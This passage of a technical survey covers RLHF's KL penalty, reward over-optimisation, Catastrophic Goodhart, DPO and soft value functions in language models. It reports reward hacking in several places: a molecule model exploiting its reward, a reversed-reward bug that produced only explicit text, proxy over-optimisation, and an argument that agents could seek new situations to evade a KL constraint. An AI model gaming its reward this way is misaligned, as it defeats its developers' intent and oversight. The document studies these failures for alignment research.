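Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the analyst has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. If the shaping in a learned reward uses $\gamma$ but someone optimises the reward with discount factor $\gamma'$, the shaping no longer cancels, and each step leaves a spurious reward of $(\gamma-\gamma')\Phi(s')$. Even a small error in the discount factor can matter, because $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large without changing the observed behaviour. The error may not show up in the data either, since for any discount factor, some reward fits the same policy. This explains why Rust's far-sighted and short-sighted models fitted equally well once he allowed any cost function.

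These results require exactly the right ranking of policies or exactly the right optimal policies, so they do not distinguish small mistakes from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between rewards after removing shaping and differences of scale. The distance ranges from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. They find that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

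For example, an agent that values one action 0.02 more than another at $\tau=1$ chooses it 50.5 per cent of the time. If fatigue lowers this to 49.5 per cent, the inferred preference reverses and the distance from the true reward rises from 0 to 1. But the measure ignores scale, and acting on the reversed preference would reduce the value this agent obtains by only 0.02 per choice.

Learning the model of choice from the same data does not solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a reward and a model of behaviour cannot both be inferred from a single data set just by preferring simple explanations. An analyst also needs outside evidence about how people choose, or assumptions that limit what they might want.

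## The KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning, from 2016

A model trained to predict text imitates the people who wrote it. Developers who want something better than imitation can fine-tune the model against a reward. But the reward usually captures only part of what makes text good, and a model that maximises it without constraint may lose much of what it learned from the data. The KL version of the soft objective suits this problem, with the original model as the reference policy. Researchers applied it to music generation before they applied it to language models.

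### Tuning a music model

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a neural network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63.3 per cent of its notes were in excessively repeated runs. They wrote a reward based on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. The state was the melody so far, the action was the next note, and a frozen copy of the original network served as the reference.

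They took the method from control theory. They cite Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and Fox, and adapted $\Psi$-learning and G-learning to neural networks. Adding a note to a melody has only one possible result, so their soft Bellman equation contains no average over next states:

$$\Psi(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{\tau}+\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)+\log\sum_{a'}e^{\Psi(s',a')}.$$

Their third method was ordinary Q-learning with $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ added to the reward. Its objective has no entropy term, so the optimal policy is deterministic, but after training they sampled notes from the softmax of the $Q$ values.

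All three methods almost eliminated repeated notes, and listeners rated their melodies significantly higher than the original network's. They rated Q-learning and $\Psi$-learning about equally, and both above G-learning. The experiment therefore supports rewarding a model for outputs that are probable under the reference model, but it shows no benefit from the entropy part of the KL term.

In a second experiment, the network wrote molecules as strings of characters. It learned to exploit the reward by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N" or long chains of carbon, so Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties for both. It still favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules, and the drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues explain that carbon was already very likely under the reference, so a KL penalty did little to discourage it.

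### From music to instructions

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Their procedure became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes several responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and people pick the best. A second network, the reward model, learns a score $r(x,y)$ such that the probability of picking response $b$ is

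$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

This is the choice formula from Rust's bus study, for a single decision at temperature 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL term: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the model's responses within the range where the reward model is valid, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic. When the model was tuned with 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88 per cent of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86 per cent when it was vivid description.

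In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the procedure to summaries of Reddit posts, using models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. In 85 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3. Scores on public language benchmarks fell despite the KL penalty, so the InstructGPT team also kept training the model on its original prediction task.

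| Paper | Task | Work credited for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Melodies and molecules | Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik, Fox |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing and summarising text | Jaques and colleagues, 2017 and 2019 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summarising posts | Jaques and colleagues, 2019 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Following instructions | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |

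The KL penalty therefore came to OpenAI from KL control, through Jaques's work on music and dialogue. Its other relationships to earlier work are resemblances. Jaques and colleagues note a connection to Ziebart's 2008 model, which they describe as KL control with a flat prior, but they did not build on it. Ziegler and colleagues cite neither Ziebart nor Todorov. They call the penalty an entropy bonus but do not cite Williams and Peng.

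### The optimum over whole responses

If we treat a whole response as one action, the earlier result for a single decision with a KL penalty applies directly. The unique optimum for each prompt is the tilted distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Human comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, but this does no harm, because $Z(x)$ absorbs the constant.

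Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this formula follows from the objective and does not depend on the training algorithm. They then derive properties of fine-tuned models by assuming that training reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close training comes to the optimum. They used a sentiment classifier as a known reward and estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by $e^{r/\tau}$. After two million training samples, the tuned model earned significantly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could not run this check at large divergences because samples from the reference almost never include the responses with the largest weights.

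The optimum can be very far from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards to variance 1 and used $\tau=0.1$ for news summaries. At that temperature, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, as in the earlier two-action example.

### Paying the penalty token by token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-ratio for a whole response is a sum over its tokens. Developers usually optimise the objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to TRPO that limits how far each update moves the policy. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes, the score from the reward model arrives with the last token, while the penalty applies at every token:

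$$r_t=-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if }y_t\text{ is the last token,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.05$, a token five times as likely under the tuned model as under the reference adds $0.080$ to the penalty, and one half as likely subtracts $0.035$. If the log-ratio averages $0.05$ over 200 tokens, the response's total log-ratio is 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and the total penalty is $0.5$.

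PPO also trains a value network to predict future rewards. These include the KL penalties on later tokens, so the network estimates a soft value, and the KL term affects more than the current token. Because Stiennon and colleagues use no discounting, and adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, the best token-by-token policy produces exactly the tilted distribution over whole responses.

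Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same $\tau$ could end at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted $\tau$ automatically, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below, by at most 2 per cent per update. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. Most later implementations keep $\tau$ fixed, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

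### The reference as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the tilted distribution using Bayes' rule. The reference is a prior over responses, $e^{r/\tau}$ is the evidence from the reward, and the optimum is the posterior. Fine-tuning is variational inference, as in the earlier argument for control as inference, but the prior is a trained language model instead of a uniformly random agent. Text has no random transitions, so conditioning on reward cannot make favourable transitions seem more likely than they are.

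Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the objective is the expected reward, and the best policy gives probability 1 to the highest-scoring response, or divides it among several tied ones. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because variety does not raise the expected reward. They cite work on translation, dialogue, story generation and other tasks in which maximising a reward made text less fluent or less diverse. Without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' model had also degenerated into strings such as "easily easily easily".

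How well the penalty prevents collapse depends on the temperature. Suppose three responses have reference probabilities of $0.5$, $0.3$ and $0.2$ and rewards of $0$, $0.5$ and $1$. At $\tau=1$, the tilted probabilities are $0.325$, $0.322$ and $0.353$. At $\tau=0.05$, the third response has probability $0.9999$. The penalty preserves variety only among responses whose rewards differ by no more than a few multiples of $\tau$.

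The Bayesian reading also does not explain the temperature. Since $e^{r/\tau}$ is $e^r$ raised to the power $1/\tau$, setting $\tau=0.05$ amounts to counting the same evidence 20 times. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on such settings. They also conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, because methods that minimise other divergences work well without it and maximising reward without a KL term leads to collapse. But this is an argument against maximising reward alone. The objective they favour is an entropy-regularised MDP, which researchers had been solving with reinforcement learning for years.

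They also mention that the Bayesian account does not explain a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Normally distributed rewards would produce this pattern. If rewards under the reference have mean 0 and variance 1, tilting moves their mean to $1/\tau$ and produces a KL divergence of $1/(2\tau^2)$, so the mean reward is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

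### Optimising an imperfect reward

The InstructGPT team said it used the penalty to reduce over-optimisation, in which a model's score keeps rising while its responses get worse. Stiennon and colleagues had already observed this in 2020, when they trained summarisers with a range of penalty coefficients. People preferred the new summaries after light optimisation, but this preference declined with further optimisation, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgements.

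A 2019 bug at OpenAI had already shown that the penalty offers only limited protection. The bug reversed the reward, but the penalty still held the model close to natural language, so its writing stayed fluent. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

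They compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$ the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ quadruples the divergence at which the gold score starts to decline. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

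They used no KL penalty in most of their experiments. At a given divergence, adding one raised the tuned model's proxy score but did not measurably improve its gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

The mathematics gives some reason to expect both effects. The tilted distribution has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence, but its derivation doesn't involve the gold reward. Müller and Cayci showed that, for the continuous-time natural policy gradient, stopping early at time $t$ is exactly equivalent to using a penalty with $\tau=1/t$. To the extent that PPO follows the same path, early stopping and a penalty are two ways to choose a point on it.

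Divergence therefore helps track over-optimisation within one training method, but no particular value is safe in general. PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, and Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly at a low divergence. Over-optimisation can also occur without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

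Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose that under the reference, true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. Tilting the reference by their sum raises the mean of each by $1/\tau$, at a KL divergence of $1/\tau^2$. Half the gain in the proxy is error, but true quality still rises as $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ without limit. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a similar model. For true quality to fall, the error must have a different distribution or depend on true quality.

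### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when the errors have a different distribution. They write the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $u$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-cu}$ for every $c>0$. They prove that if $U$ is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average $U$ with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

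The construction slightly raises the probability of extremely high-reward responses. Suppose that under the reference policy the reward exceeds $u$ with probability $u^{-2}$, for $u\ge1$, so its average is 2. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces them once in 2,000 responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises the average reward by about 10 with a divergence of $0.005$ nats. With a threshold of one million, the same gain requires $0.00007$ nats. If the reward exceeded $u$ with probability $e^{-u}$, raising its average by 10 would require at least $7.6$ nats.

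If $V$ is light-tailed, such a small divergence cannot move its average far from its value under the reference model. The policy therefore earns an enormous reward but is barely more useful than the reference model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. In the soft objective, $Z$ is infinite at every temperature, so the tilted distribution does not exist. This cannot happen with a bounded reward, such as a checker's score of 0 or 1.

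The result is much better when $X$ and $V$ are independent and both light-tailed. In that case, if $V$ has no upper limit, then under mild conditions its average under the optimal policy grows without limit as $\tau$ falls to zero. But independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues expect it to fail in practice.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. Scores for random token strings looked light-tailed for one reward model and were ambiguous for the other. They then searched for a token sequence with an unusually high reward. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and gain only about $0.02$ in reward, making it a very poor exploit. These tests do not measure the error itself, and future rewards may have different tails.

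Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that harmful policies with low divergence exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They are more pessimistic about training towards a fixed divergence, the method Ziegler and colleagues used, because they expect a model to gain more reward by making its exploits more extreme and sacrificing ordinary quality. Their argument for this is informal.

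Kwa and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw and colleagues, who showed that a penalty on action probabilities can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in the states the agent visits instead. This change may not help with heavy tails, because that weakness comes from KL divergence itself and so applies to both penalties.

### References that only imitate

Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that the penalty can fail because of the reference, even if the reward has no heavy tails. Developers want to keep a model close to what trusted people would do, but the reference only predicts what those people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a cautious predictor has to allow for many possibilities, including some that those people would never choose.

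Suppose the predictor is Bayesian and gives a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that, in some new situation, people would switch to a certain simple behaviour. It then gives that whole course of behaviour a probability of at least one in a million, so an agent can follow it with a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most $\log 10^6$, or 13.8 nats, however long it continues. If the hypothesis and the truth have made the same predictions in every situation so far, past data do not reduce the hypothesis's weight relative to the truth. An agent that benefits from the behaviour can also seek out a new situation in which to adopt it.

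The carbon chains in Sequence Tutor are a modest precedent, since the reference there also gave a high probability to something its designers did not want. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but they found suggestive evidence when they fine-tuned a language model. Their argument depends on how much probability a real model gives to harmful behaviour in new situations, which is hard to measure.

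### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how over-optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A developer has $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a divergence budget of $K$ nats. The average gain over the reference is then at most

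$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. The first, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, is the gain from tilting a normal distribution by $K$ nats. The second arises because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. On average, at most $2pM$ of these responses are relevant to a prompt, and the best of $N$ independent normal values exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. Aouad and colleagues also construct sets of comparisons that achieve the bound up to a constant factor, for both exact and noisy preferences.

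The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $M=100{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, the data support a budget of about 7.6 nats and a gain of at most $3.9\sigma$. Doubling the useful budget to 15.2 nats would take about 200 million comparisons and raise the maximum gain by only 41 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used up to 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts. The predicted dependence on $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted with an $R^2$ of 97 to 99 per cent, clearly better than a linear or square-root curve. The dependence also held with noisy labels and for both best-of-$n$ and tilting. As in 2022, the gold standard was a model, so the experiment does not capture human judges' inconsistencies or blind spots.

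The theory leaves out generalisation because it treats rewards as independent, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses. A better reward model should learn more from the same data and allow a weaker penalty. Consistent with this, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that reducing $\tau$ from $0.05$ to $0.0325$ helped when training with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones.

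The theory also assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing which responses are good. Ziegler and colleagues had already tried collecting new comparisons of the model's responses as it improved. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained this way to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's responses, but the method made little difference for stylistic continuations.

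Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, explain why collecting new data can matter for hard problems. They study the same KL-regularised objective, but their learner observes noisy rewards instead of comparisons and sees each step of a solution only after getting the previous one right. If all responses come from the reference policy and the penalty is weak, the shortfall from the optimum can shrink only logarithmically with the amount of data. A learner that samples from its current policy reduces the shortfall much faster, as a power of the amount of data, because it concentrates its samples on responses that reveal the next step.

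## Soft value functions inside language models, 2023 to 2026

The tilted distribution gives a probability to every complete response, but a language model generates one token at a time. Sampling from the tilted distribution this way requires a soft value function, which measures how promising each unfinished response is. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers showed that a fine-tuned model's token probabilities contain much of this information. They used it to train models without a reward model, to reinterpret ordinary next-token prediction, and to steer models without retraining them.

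### The value of an unfinished text

In the token-level MDP, the state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. The next state is the same text with the token added, written $s\oplus a$. Suppose there is no discounting and the only reward is $R$, which arrives when the text is complete. With a KL penalty, the soft Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{V(s\oplus a)/\tau},$$

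with $V=R$ for a finished text. As in Todorov's control problem, the equation is linear in $e^{V/\tau}$. Substituting it into itself until every text is finished gives

$$V(s)=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{R/\tau}\mid s\big],$$

where the reference model writes the rest of the text. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $\exp((V(s\oplus a)-V(s))/\tau)$.

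Suppose each response has two tokens, each a or b, with a uniform reference and $\tau=1$. The rewards are 2 for aa, 0 for ab, and 1 for both ba and bb. The average reward is 1 whichever token comes first, but the soft value is $\log\big(\tfrac12e^2+\tfrac12\big)=1.434$ after a and 1 after b. The soft value of the prompt is $1.240$, so the best policy starts with a with probability $\tfrac12e^{1.434-1.240}=0.607$.

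| Response | Reward | Probability of first token | Probability of second token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.607 | 0.881 | 0.534 |
| ab | 0 | 0.607 | 0.119 | 0.072 |
| ba | 1 | 0.393 | 0.500 | 0.197 |
| bb | 1 | 0.393 | 0.500 | 0.197 |

The products are the tilted probabilities of whole responses. The tilted probability of aa, for example, is $\tfrac14e^2/3.456$, where $3.456$ is the average of $e^R$. The policy favours a as the first token because it can then choose the better second token most of the time.

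*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the soft value as an interpolation between the average and highest reward, with the temperature setting the balance. The value also depends on the reference. If the reference produced a second *a* after the first only 1 per cent of the time, the value after the first *a* at $\tau=1$ would drop from $1.434$ to $0.062$.

### Direct preference optimisation

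Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the two steps of RLHF, fitting a reward model and then maximising its score, with a single supervised one. They started from the formula for the tilted distribution and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible responses. However, RLHF's choice formula, called the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options, uses only the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

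$$\sigma\Big(\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big),\qquad\sigma(u)=\frac1{1+e^{-u}}.$$

In the example, the log-ratio is $0.760$ for aa and $-1.240$ for ab. The difference is 2, the same as the difference in reward, so a person would prefer aa in 88 per cent of comparisons.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces $\pi^*$ in the expression above with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$. It then maximises the probability of the recorded choices by minimising the average negative logarithm of that expression. Reward models are usually fitted in the same way, but in DPO the reward is $\hat r=\tau\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Under mild assumptions, Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, and this constant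 affects neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy.

The gradient of the DPO loss for one comparison is

$$-\tau\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The update is scaled by a weight that starts at one half, when the model matches the reference model, and falls to $0.12$ once the preferred response leads by 2 in implicit reward. Without this weight, the model's output could degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and did as well or better at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO needs no sampling from the model during training.

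DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when the comparison probabilities are known exactly for enough pairs of responses. Real data sets don't meet this condition. Most pairs have only one label, so the loss on each keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows, whatever the value of $\tau$. Training can therefore push the model much further from the reference than the KL penalty would allow.

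The second problem is that the loss constrains only the responses in the data. If people compare only aa with ab, DPO requires odds of about 7.4 to 1 between them but leaves the probabilities of ba and bb unconstrained. A policy that gives aa a probability of $0.0088$ and ab $0.0012$ fits the comparison as well as the tilted distribution does. A separate reward model would have to extrapolate rewards for ba and bb, but reinforcement learning would then adjust their probabilities to match those rewards.

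Developers often see the probability of preferred responses fall during DPO training, along with that of rejected ones. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain this with an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The right-hand side is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. In the example, the average log-ratio is $-0.240$ even at the exact optimum. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from it. Their average log-probability must then fall during DPO. It fell in an experiment on Reddit summaries, but there was no clear trend without the preliminary fine-tuning. The identity holds wherever the policy moves, so we cannot use it to determine whether the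 lost probability goes to better or worse responses.

### What a token's log-ratio means

DPO treats a whole response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues rederived it in 2024 for the token-level MDP, where each token may have its own reward. For the optimal policy, the soft Bellman equation gives

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s\oplus a)-V(s),$$

with $V=0$ for finished texts, since the reward for the last token is now in $r$. Adding this up over a response cancels the intermediate values, as in path consistency learning, and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value then cancels between the two responses, just as $Z(x)$ did. The resulting loss is identical to the original one, because the log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens. So the new derivation does not change the algorithm, but it gives each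 token's log-ratio a meaning, as the soft advantage of that token over the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is "always the optimal soft Q-functions for some reward function". Its logits, the scores that the softmax turns into token probabilities, correspond to $Q/\tau$. This holds even for an untrained network with random weights, because by the inverse soft Bellman equation any policy that gives every token positive probability is optimal for some reward. Only training on preferences connects that reward to what people want.

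The logits also do not determine a unique reward, since adding a constant to all of them after a given prefix changes the reward by potential shaping but not the policy. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) had already used this degree of freedom to define an energy function inside an ordinary next-token model.

If the log-ratios are soft advantages, they should show which tokens made a response good or bad. In the example, the optimal policy's log-ratios are:

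| Response | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 |
| ab | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 |
| ba or bb | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |

All the blame for ab correctly falls on its second token. These figures assume that training has reached the optimum, and a single comparison provides information about only some of them. When two responses begin with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel from the loss, so comparing aa with ab gives no information about the first a. The network must generalise from other comparisons to assign credit to that token.

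The evidence that token-level log-ratios can locate errors is qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios stood out at both errors and were similar for most other tokens. A few such examples do not establish how often the method finds errors, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study.

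### Judging unfinished solutions

Potential shaping cancels when people compare finished responses to the same prompt, but not when they compare unfinished ones. If judges see only the first token of each response in the example, a judge who counts reward so far is indifferent, because neither a nor b has earned any yet. The log-ratio is $0.434$ higher for a than for b, and shaping could make the reward for either token higher by any amount.

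Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, propose that people judge an unfinished solution by where they expect it to lead, which depends on who will finish it. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the response. Their score for a token is its log-ratio minus the future divergence of $\mu$ from the optimal policy:

$$\tau\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}-\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{\text{later steps}}\gamma^{\,l}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)\Big],$$

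where $l$ counts the steps after the current one. This is minus the regret, the amount by which choosing the token and letting $\mu$ continue falls short of the best soft value. Shaping does not affect it. In the example, if $\mu$ finishes the response at random, the divergence is $0.434$ after a and zero after b. Both tokens then score $-0.240$, as one would expect when both lead to the same average reward. If $\mu$ continues optimally, a leads by $0.434$.

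In practice, Kim and colleagues estimate the divergence using the single recorded continuation. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, their method won 36.6 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to test instruction following, compared with 23.9 per cent for DPO, after correction for length. On GSM8K, which contains primary-school mathematics problems, their method scored 80.5 per cent and DPO 77.3 per cent.

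However, KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, came close to the regret method on both tests, scoring 34.7 and 79.7 per cent. With a 4-billion-parameter model, KTO beat the regret method on all five mathematics benchmarks. The regret method's gains over DPO therefore do not show that people judge by regret.

### Next-token models and whole-sequence energies

An energy-based model scores complete responses and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax over all possible responses. The tilted distribution has this form, with the score $R/\tau+\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Because the score depends on the whole text, the probability of a beginning depends on its possible endings, whereas a next-token model computes each token's probability from the preceding text alone. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) had already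 compared the two kinds of model and described next-token models as policies whose states are prefixes.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that the two are equivalent if responses have a maximum length and each model can represent any function. To convert an energy-based model, write its score as a sum of token scores $r(s,a)$, putting the whole score on the last token if necessary. The logits of the matching next-token model are then

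$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V_q(s\oplus a),\qquad V_q(s)=\log\sum_a e^{q(s,a)},$$

with $q=r$ for the token that ends the response. This is the soft Bellman equation with $\tau=\gamma=1$. Blondel and colleagues derive it from the chain rule of probability, by adding up the probabilities of all responses that share a prefix. Each token lengthens the text, so no state ever recurs, and one backward pass solves the equation without any contraction argument.

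Converting logits to token scores takes far less computation than converting scores to logits. The scores follow from $r(s,a)=q(s,a)-V_q(s\oplus a)$, which requires summing about 5 million exponentials for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a response of 100 tokens. Converting scores to logits involves every possible continuation, of which there are about $10^{470}$.

Ordinary next-token training avoids the computationally demanding conversion. On example texts, it has the same lowest possible loss as training an energy-based model, and its optimum already contains the values $V_q$. This holds because the frequency of a first token in the data is the total frequency of all the texts that begin with it. Blondel and colleagues confirmed the result with models small enough to compute the partition function exactly. The two losses reached the same minimum and stayed close throughout training.

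In 2024 Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that next-token training is short-sighted, because at each step the model is given the correct text so far and learns to predict only the next token. Blondel and colleagues reply that a model at the optimum of this training does take later tokens into account, so failures to plan must come from not reaching the optimum.

The theorem does not guarantee that a real network can closely approximate the correct next-token probabilities. Suppose a prompt gives the product of two large primes, and the response must begin with the smaller one. The correct probabilities exist, but computing them means factoring the number before writing anything. An energy-based model only has to check a complete answer, which is easier. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry, noting that a next-token model must work out the value of all possible futures from the prefix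 alone. They cite a result that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can approximate the required logits to any accuracy, but its internal dimension must grow with the vocabulary.

They also show that if every logit is within $\epsilon$ of its correct value and responses have at most $T$ tokens, the KL divergence between the two models is at most $2T\epsilon$. For 1,000 tokens, this bound guarantees a divergence below 1 nat only if the errors are below $0.0005$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, improves the bound to $T\epsilon^2/2$, which allows errors of up to about $0.045$. Even this limit is hard to meet, because it must hold after every possible prefix.

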